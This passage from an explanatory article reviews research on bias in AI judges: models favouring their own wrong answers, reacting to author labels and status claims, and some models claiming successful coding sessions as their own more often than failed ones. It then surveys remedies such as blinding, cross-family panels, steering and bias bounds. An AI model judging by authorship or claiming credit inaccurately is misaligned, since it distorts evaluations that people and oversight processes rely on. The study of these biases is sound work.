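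Recognition fell by 1 to 3 points, and the judges' choice of their own wrong answers fell by 3 to 7. The changes are consistent but modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The figures don't support a simple link between recognition and preference, since Mistral's preference fell the most although it had almost never identified its own answer.

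To check whether the edits worked by making the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had people compare 500 pairs of original and edited answers, and they found no difference in quality across 2,500 judgements. Judges also changed their preferences much less when the edited answer belonged to another model. The comparison with other models' answers matters because Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of favouritism in two of three judges on the same reading task. Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more often. Llama 3.1 8B was similar, while Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers by 6.5 points. Any test of obfuscation should therefore also apply the same edits to other models' wrong answers.

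Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer. The judge's recognition of its own answers and its harmful self-preference both rose. The researchers' explanation is that a judge without stylistic cues picks the answer it agrees with, then labels that answer as its own. The judge had already chosen its own answer as the correct one, so the rival's looks wrong however it is phrased.

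The increase is clear, but the evidence for the explanation is mixed. In a further test, the researchers attached the judge's style of reasoning to the rival's correct option, and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges chose the correct option more often, which suggests that familiar reasoning can influence a judge more than agreement with its own answer. The two weaker judges chose it less often. Paraphrasing can also weaken an argument, especially one that supports an answer the rewriting model would reject, and the human check covered only the synonym edits. If the paraphrases were weaker, the judges had a good reason to reject them.

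If a judge prefers an answer because it and the writer reach the same conclusion, rewriting the answer cannot remove that preference. A judge that would itself choose B will prefer answers that choose B, whoever wrote them. If B is wrong, the error comes from misjudging the question, not from bias about the author, so the remedy is a better judge or an answer key.

A small test on code gave encouraging but weak results. A third model rewrote programs in a different style, keeping their comments, and the researchers discarded the 2% whose output changed. After the rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B correctly chose the rival's program more often against five of six rivals, and Llama 3.1 70B did so against three of six. Results against the other rivals didn't change. Some of these comparisons seem to involve fewer than ten programs. Rewriting also didn't always reduce self-recognition. Llama 3.1's accuracy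 at telling its own programs from those of one rival rose from 33% to 56%.

The choice of rewriter matters because the rewriter adds its own style. If the judge's model does the rewriting, every text may look like the judge's work. Having an unrelated model rewrite all the candidates in the same way is safer. Mahbub and Feng edited only one answer in each pair, which requires knowing which answer is the judge's. They didn't test editing both answers.

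### A pull request before and after blinding

Suppose a coding agent has fixed the way a booking website handles leap years, and the same model now has to review the change. An engineer, Dana Reyes, submitted it. This is what the judge would receive before and after blinding:

| Part of the request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the conversation | The judge's previous turn | A user message in a new conversation |
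| Author | Dana Reyes, Principal Engineer | No author line |
| Description | "February 2100 should have 28 days. Our head of security has checked this fix." | "February 2100 should have 28 days." |
| Commit message | "Fix leap years", with Claude as co-author | "Fix leap years" |
| Footer | A note that Claude Code generated the change | No footer |
| Earlier review | "Approved, but an empty date crashes line 14", signed by a senior engineer | "Check whether an empty date crashes line 14." |
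| Comment in the code | "Dana's fix: 2100 is not a leap year" | "2100 is not a leap year" |
| Test results | 41 of 42 tests pass | 41 of 42 tests pass |
| Changed code | Ten lines | The same ten lines |

The blinded version keeps the first sentence of the description because the judge needs to know what the code should do. It omits the security chief's opinion because the judge can't check it. It also drops the opinion in the earlier review but keeps the useful observation, rewritten as a request to verify the fault, because notes that asserted a fault swayed a judge far more than notes that asked it to verify one. A stricter system would first collect a verdict without the observation, then ask about line 14 separately.

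The ten lines themselves still carry the agent's style. A third model could restyle them, but the project would then have to rerun all its tests, and the judge would no longer be assessing the code the project is about to accept. For a review that decides whether to merge a change, leaving the code alone and using a judge from another model family usually makes more sense.

### What blinding costs

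The most common drawback of hiding the cues is lost context. If the judge sees only the finished work, it doesn't see the requirements, and without them it can't tell whether a program does what the customer asked. Song compared reviews with and without the requirements for three models. Without them, F1 rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker models and fell by 0.2 for the strongest. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the pattern depends on how the analysis treats failed reviews, so the results don't show that hiding the requirements helps. The planted errors may also have been visible without the requirements, but a judge would need the requirements to notice that a working program solves the wrong problem.

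Blinding also hides the author's track record from the judge, but a later step can still look it up through the item's code.

Rewriting can change the quality that the judge is supposed to measure, most obviously in essays and stories, where style is part of the work, but also in code, where readability matters. Even edits that preserve quality can make some judges less accurate. In Mahbub and Feng's study, the two-word edits raised accuracy across all pairs with one right answer for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown strong harmful self-preference. The edits helped DeepSeek-V3 reject some of its own wrong answers, but also made it reject right ones.

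Some authors can be guessed from the content of their work, and the developer cannot hide these clues without changing what the work is about. A scientific paper may cite its authors' earlier work, and a patch may concern a part of the program that only one team maintains. GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote most papers in the prestige audit, and a simple classifier could often identify a model from its choice of story ingredients alone.

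### Checking that the blinding worked

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking the judge who wrote the work, before and after blinding, and comparing its guesses with the truth. They should ask in a separate conversation from the grading, because the question could influence the scores.

Plain accuracy is misleading here. If the judge wrote 20 of 100 patches, it can score 80% by always answering "not me". Wang and colleagues use balanced accuracy instead:

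balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" if the judge wrote it) + P("not me" if it didn't)]

A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. If balanced accuracy falls from 80% to near 50% after blinding, the judge can no longer reliably identify its own work, at least when asked in that way.

Some wordings of the question can make a judge seem worse at telling who wrote a text than it is. In coding sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% when asked plainly who had written the earlier turns, and 86% when the question explained how someone could have inserted them and which signs to look for. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on the plain question but 52% on one that asked it to reason first. The check should therefore use several wordings and report the highest score.

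The quality of the work can also distort the judge's guesses about who wrote it. Some models, including Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful coding sessions as their own more often than failed ones. If a judge with this habit really does succeed more often than other models, it will seem to recognize its own work. The test set therefore needs the same mixture of good and bad work from each author.

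Even if a judge guesses authorship no better than chance, the blinding may not have worked, because a wrong guess can also bias a verdict. For example, the judge might penalise work that it wrongly believes a teenager wrote. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes how six leading models misjudged authors' ages, with poorly calibrated confidence. When the researchers revealed the truth and asked for an explanation, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 cases, such as taking enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. Anyone testing a blinded judge should therefore also compare the scores it gives to equally good items that it attributes to different authors. A difference would suggest bias but not prove it, since the judge may credit better work to more impressive authors.

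The second check is to repeat the label swap on the whole system. The researcher makes two copies of a stored record that differ only in the author's details, and sends both through the blinding step. If ordinary software does the redaction, the two raw requests should be identical. Any difference is a leak, which the researcher can find before the judge reads anything. If a model does the redaction, its wording may vary between runs, so the researcher also has to compare verdicts. Swapping the labels should change no more verdicts than rerunning the same request does.

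The number of records limits what this test can rule out. If a fraction p of requests leak, the chance of seeing no leak in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 100 clean requests are still compatible with a leak rate of about 3%, and 300 with a rate of about 1%. The sample should include records with unusual features, such as long discussions, several authors or replayed conversations, because redaction rules are most likely to miss something in these.

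The swap can't detect clues in the work itself, because both copies contain the same work. To check for those, the researcher has to put all the answers through the same rewriting and then repeat the test for self-preference, with other models' wrong answers as the control. Running the judge with and without blinding on answers known to be right or wrong shows whether blinding has made it less accurate.

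## What helps when the cues cannot be hidden?

Some cues stay in the judge's input however carefully a developer redacts it. These include the style and content of the work, and the invisible watermarks that Popov mentions, since EU law now requires AI providers to mark synthetic text in machine-readable form. A monitor may also need to see the whole session in which an agent acted, and some reviews, such as deciding who may publish a program's releases, require the author's history.

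The remaining remedies leave the cue in place and try to limit its effect on the verdict.

### Scoring under every label

If a judge has to see a label, a developer can have it score each report once under every possible label and average the scores. Suppose a person and an AI write equally good reports, and the judge would give each one 7.0 without a label. The label "human" changes the score to 6.8 and the label "AI" changes it to 6.2, so with true labels the person's report scores 0.6 higher. If the judge scores each report under both labels, both reports average 6.5.

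However, both reports are still half a point below their unlabelled score. Each labelled score has three parts:

score = q + c + d

Here q is the unlabelled score of 7.0, c is a shift of −0.5 that both labels cause, and d is +0.3 for "human" and −0.3 for "AI". Averaging the two labelled scores cancels d but leaves c, which can come from anything the labelled prompts share, such as an extra sentence.

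The shift common to different authorship labels varies between judges. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the average effect of the labels "your own" and "another language model" was to raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores by 0.27 points and lower Llama 4 Maverick's by 0.29, compared with their unlabelled scores. If the shift is the same for every item, it doesn't affect one judge's ranking, but it does matter when answers must reach a pass mark or when a developer replaces one judge with another.

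Measuring the average label effect once and subtracting it from later scores would take fewer scoring runs, but it would remove only the part of the effect that is the same for every text. In a second study by Popov, three judges scored 90 AI-written texts under eight filenames. That shared part made up 64% of the label-related variance for GPT-6.1 Sol and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a fixed correction would leave most of Sonnet's bias in place. Each item needs its own score under each label, which doubles the number of scoring runs when there are two labels.

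In a pairwise comparison, averaging turns every choice that follows the label into a tie. This is fair, but it discards any information the judge had about which answer was better. Awuni and colleagues had the same problem with answer order. Their judges reversed 55% of choices when the answers swapped places, and counting these as ties also hid any real preference.

Averaging over labels does not remove a judge's reaction to the text itself. In Popov's second study, with a neutral filename, Argon scored texts from its own family 0.55 points higher than its general strictness and the writer's general standing predicted. Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Sonnet scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. Putting Argon's own family name on those texts, instead of a rival's, added only 0.16 points, and averaging would remove only that part.

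### A judge from another family

The simplest defence against this kind of favouritism is to use a judge from a different model family. Awuni and colleagues found that answers gained an average of 6.7 percentage points when the judge came from their own family. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots. They didn't recalculate the ranking, but the comparison suggests that the choice of judge could change the order near the top.

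When the candidates come from several families, a single judge can't be unrelated to all of them. A panel with one judge per family gives each candidate at most one judge from its own family. In the same study, panel make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

A panel dilutes a judge's preference for its own family's texts, but not a bias that all its members share. With Popov's three judges, Argon's 0.55-point bonus for its own family's texts would add only 0.18 points to the panel's average. But all three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 points. The panel's average penalty is 0.12 points, and adding more judges with the same bias would not reduce it.

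### Why nine judges can be worth two

Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel improves accuracy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the panel is equivalent to k independent judges when φ is 0 and to a single judge when φ is 1.

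Kohli asked nine judges from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many such judges were added, the panel would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. The correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among newer models would lower the limit to 1.8.

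The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Equally good judges whose errors were independent would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Mixing model families helped little because errors correlated almost as strongly between families (about 0.39) as within them (about 0.44). The pair with the most correlated errors, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

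*SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check product labels for online shops, gives a more encouraging result for panels. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a family helped more than adding another prompt. Asking the same model repeatedly seems to help least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, taking five votes from one small Qwen model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

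A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, because identifying the best judge requires an answer key. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, so a modest test set is enough to check how independent a panel's judges are.

### Measuring the cue's effect and damping it

Agreement among judges can't show whether they are responding to quality or to a cue. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) tests this with an experiment. It changes something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's layout, has the same judges score both versions, and records how much each judge's score changed in a list Δ. Averaging the products ΔΔᵀ over many pairs gives a matrix G, which shows how strongly the judges react and which judges' scores tend to shift together.

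The next step damps the directions in which scores moved most:

x̃ = x − αGx / λ

The list x holds the judges' scores for an item, λ is the largest eigenvalue of G (the size of the strongest reaction), and α sets the strength of the damping from 0 to 1. Finally, the method chooses a weight for each judge by maximising

Var(w·x̃) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²)

The numerator favours weights that separate the items clearly. The denominator penalises weights that respond to the irrelevant changes, and ρ limits how far the weights adapt to those changes.

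Suppose an expert's name raises judge A's score by 2 points and judge B's by 1, while a real improvement raises both by 1. The plain average of the two scores then rises by 1.5 points for the name and only 1 for the improvement. Full damping removes the part of any score change that follows the name's 2-to-1 pattern, so the name no longer has an effect, and the improvement changes A's score by −0.2 and B's by +0.4. Multiplying A's change by −1 and B's by 2, then adding the results, gives a gain of 1 point for the improvement.

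The method works here because the judges react differently to the name and to quality. If the name raised both scores equally, its effect would look just like an improvement in quality, and removing it would also remove the effect of quality. Popov's judges may be close to this case, since their penalties for AI labels were nearly equal.

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire with panels of 11 or 20 small open models on 12 datasets. Compared with the best existing way of combining scores, it reduced the error on numerical ratings by 7.4% on average and by up to 26.8%. On tasks with two possible answers, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points on average and by up to 5.3, although it fell slightly on one dataset of online comments. On three datasets, tuning turned the damping off entirely, so the method relied on the weights alone.

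Those gains came from calibrating on formatting, length and presentation, so they aren't evidence about author labels. A separate test used fake references, which are closer to a status cue. Adding them moved the panel's score by 0.23 points with VoirDire, 0.29 with the best alternative and 0.33 with a plain average.

One version of that test used an authorship cue for calibration, the line "Author: a PhD-qualified specialist in this subject." This reduced the reaction to fake references as much as calibrating on fake references did, which suggests that the two cues affect these judges in similar ways. But the researchers didn't measure how much the panel still reacted to the author line.

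### Steering the judge from inside

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list v, the steering vector, to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B. The judge compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided by majority vote which was better. The researchers built one kind of vector by subtracting the judge's average activations in biased choices from those in unbiased ones, and another by training it to make the right choice more likely.

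The table shows how often each method changed the judge's original choice. A perfect method would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the others.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Trained vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
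| Trained vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vectors mostly made the judge reject its own work, whether or not it deserved to win. Suppose the judge chooses its own summary 100 times and is right 70 times. With authors hidden, the averaged vector corrects 29 of the 30 errors but reverses 61 of the right choices, so errors rise from 30 to 62. Fine-tuning corrects about 15 errors and creates 8, which leaves 23. However, the paper describes fine-tuning on all the examples of the three kinds, so that result may not hold for new examples.

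The experiment also did not include a comparison with other models' inferior summaries, so some of the "unjustified" self-preference may have been ordinary misjudgement. Roytburg and colleagues later found that this was true of most of the cases they examined.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven kinds of cue, including the prefixes "GPT-4:" and "GPT-2:" and statements about the author's social group. The "GPT-2:" prefix lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 0.38 points out of 10, while "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. For three kinds of unfavourable cue, subtracting a matching steering vector brought scores close to normal. A vector for a different cue had less than half the effect, so a developer would need to know which cue was affecting the scores. The researchers present steering as a way to test what causes the bias, not as a remedy.

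Their other use of the judge's activations, to predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue, may be more practical. A simple classifier applied to the activations did this with an AUROC of 0.82 on three new benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. A developer could use these predictions to send doubtful verdicts to a person without altering the judge.

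### A guarantee about the size of the bias

Bias-bounded evaluation limits how far a given kind of irrelevant change can move the reported scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, state the guarantee as

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

D is a fixed batch of work, D′ is the same batch after a random irrelevant change, and M gives the reported scores. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the change has at most a 1% chance of moving the list of scores by a distance of more than 0.5.

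The method first measures how far such changes typically move the judge's scores, a quantity written here as S. It then pulls all scores towards a central value, multiplying their distances from it by a factor s, and adds random noise. The guarantee requires

τ > s × S × √(2/δ)

If S is 0.3, then s must be below about 0.12, so two answers that were 2 points apart end up less than a quarter of a point apart.

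Pulling all scores towards the centre by the same factor doesn't change their order, so if a label has lifted a worse answer above a better one, the worse answer stays ahead unless the noise reverses them. The theorem allows any amount of noise up to a maximum, so the noise doesn't provide the guarantee, and less of it preserves the judge's scores better. The main benefit is that the reported scores no longer make small differences look reliable.

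On 500 chatbot questions with four judges, the processed scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and most correlations were above 80%. The correlation measures how much of the judge's ranking survived, including any bias, so a high figure doesn't show that the ranking became fairer.

The method needs a measurable bias, because S comes from changing the input and observing the scores. An author label is easy to swap, but style is much harder to change because a rewrite may also change the quality. The guarantee covers only the batch and the kind of change tested, plus any unknown bias whose effect is no larger. Feuer and colleagues tested the method on formatting and on how closely judges followed their rubrics, not on authorship.

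### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost | Evidence on authorship cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over labels | Control of the prompt | One run per label | Studies measured the label effects but didn't test averaging as a remedy |
| Judge from another family | A second model | The second model may be a weaker judge | Tested on family preference in unlabelled text |
| Panel | Several models | One run per judge | Tested mainly on accuracy |
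| VoirDire | A panel's scores and some graded examples | Extra runs for calibration | Used an author line for calibration, but measured effects on formatting and references |
| Activation steering | Access to the model's activations | Reverses many right choices | Tested on one small judge's self-preference |
| Bias-bounded evaluation | Scores and a measurable bias | Compressed, noisier scores | None |

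None of these studies compares the remedies on the same authorship cues. When a stated label has to stay, averaging is the easiest remedy to justify, because it removes the difference between labels by construction. When the cue is style, a capable judge from another model family is the better first choice. Developers who can reach a model only through its provider's interface can't use steering, and its results so far don't make it attractive to other developers. Longer reasoning sometimes helps a judge find its own mistakes, but it doesn't reliably make the judge impartial.

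### Giving the judge less to decide

Tests and formal proofs, which software can verify step by step, reduce the need for these remedies because the results don't depend on the author's name. Suppose a label flips 10% of a judge's verdicts. If tests settle 80 of 100 cases, the label can affect only the other 20, so it flips about 2 verdicts instead of 10. The number will be higher if those 20 are the hardest to check, since labels seem to matter most in such cases.

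A reference answer gives the judge a narrower question. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and asked three judges whether an AI reviewer had found each one, so the judges didn't have to assess the review as a whole. When they split two to one, the judge from the reviewer's own model family dissented in 25% of cases in astrophysics and 23% in machine learning, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These totals don't rule out favouritism, because a judge that favoured its own family would dissent less often when the majority said the reviewer had found the error and more often when the majority said it hadn't.

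Tests cover only what someone thought to check, and a formal proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one intended. A patch can also pass every test and still be unreadable. The judge has to assess what the tests and proofs miss, but ordinary software should reject any patch that fails a required test, so that the judge can't excuse the failure because of a note from a supposed expert.
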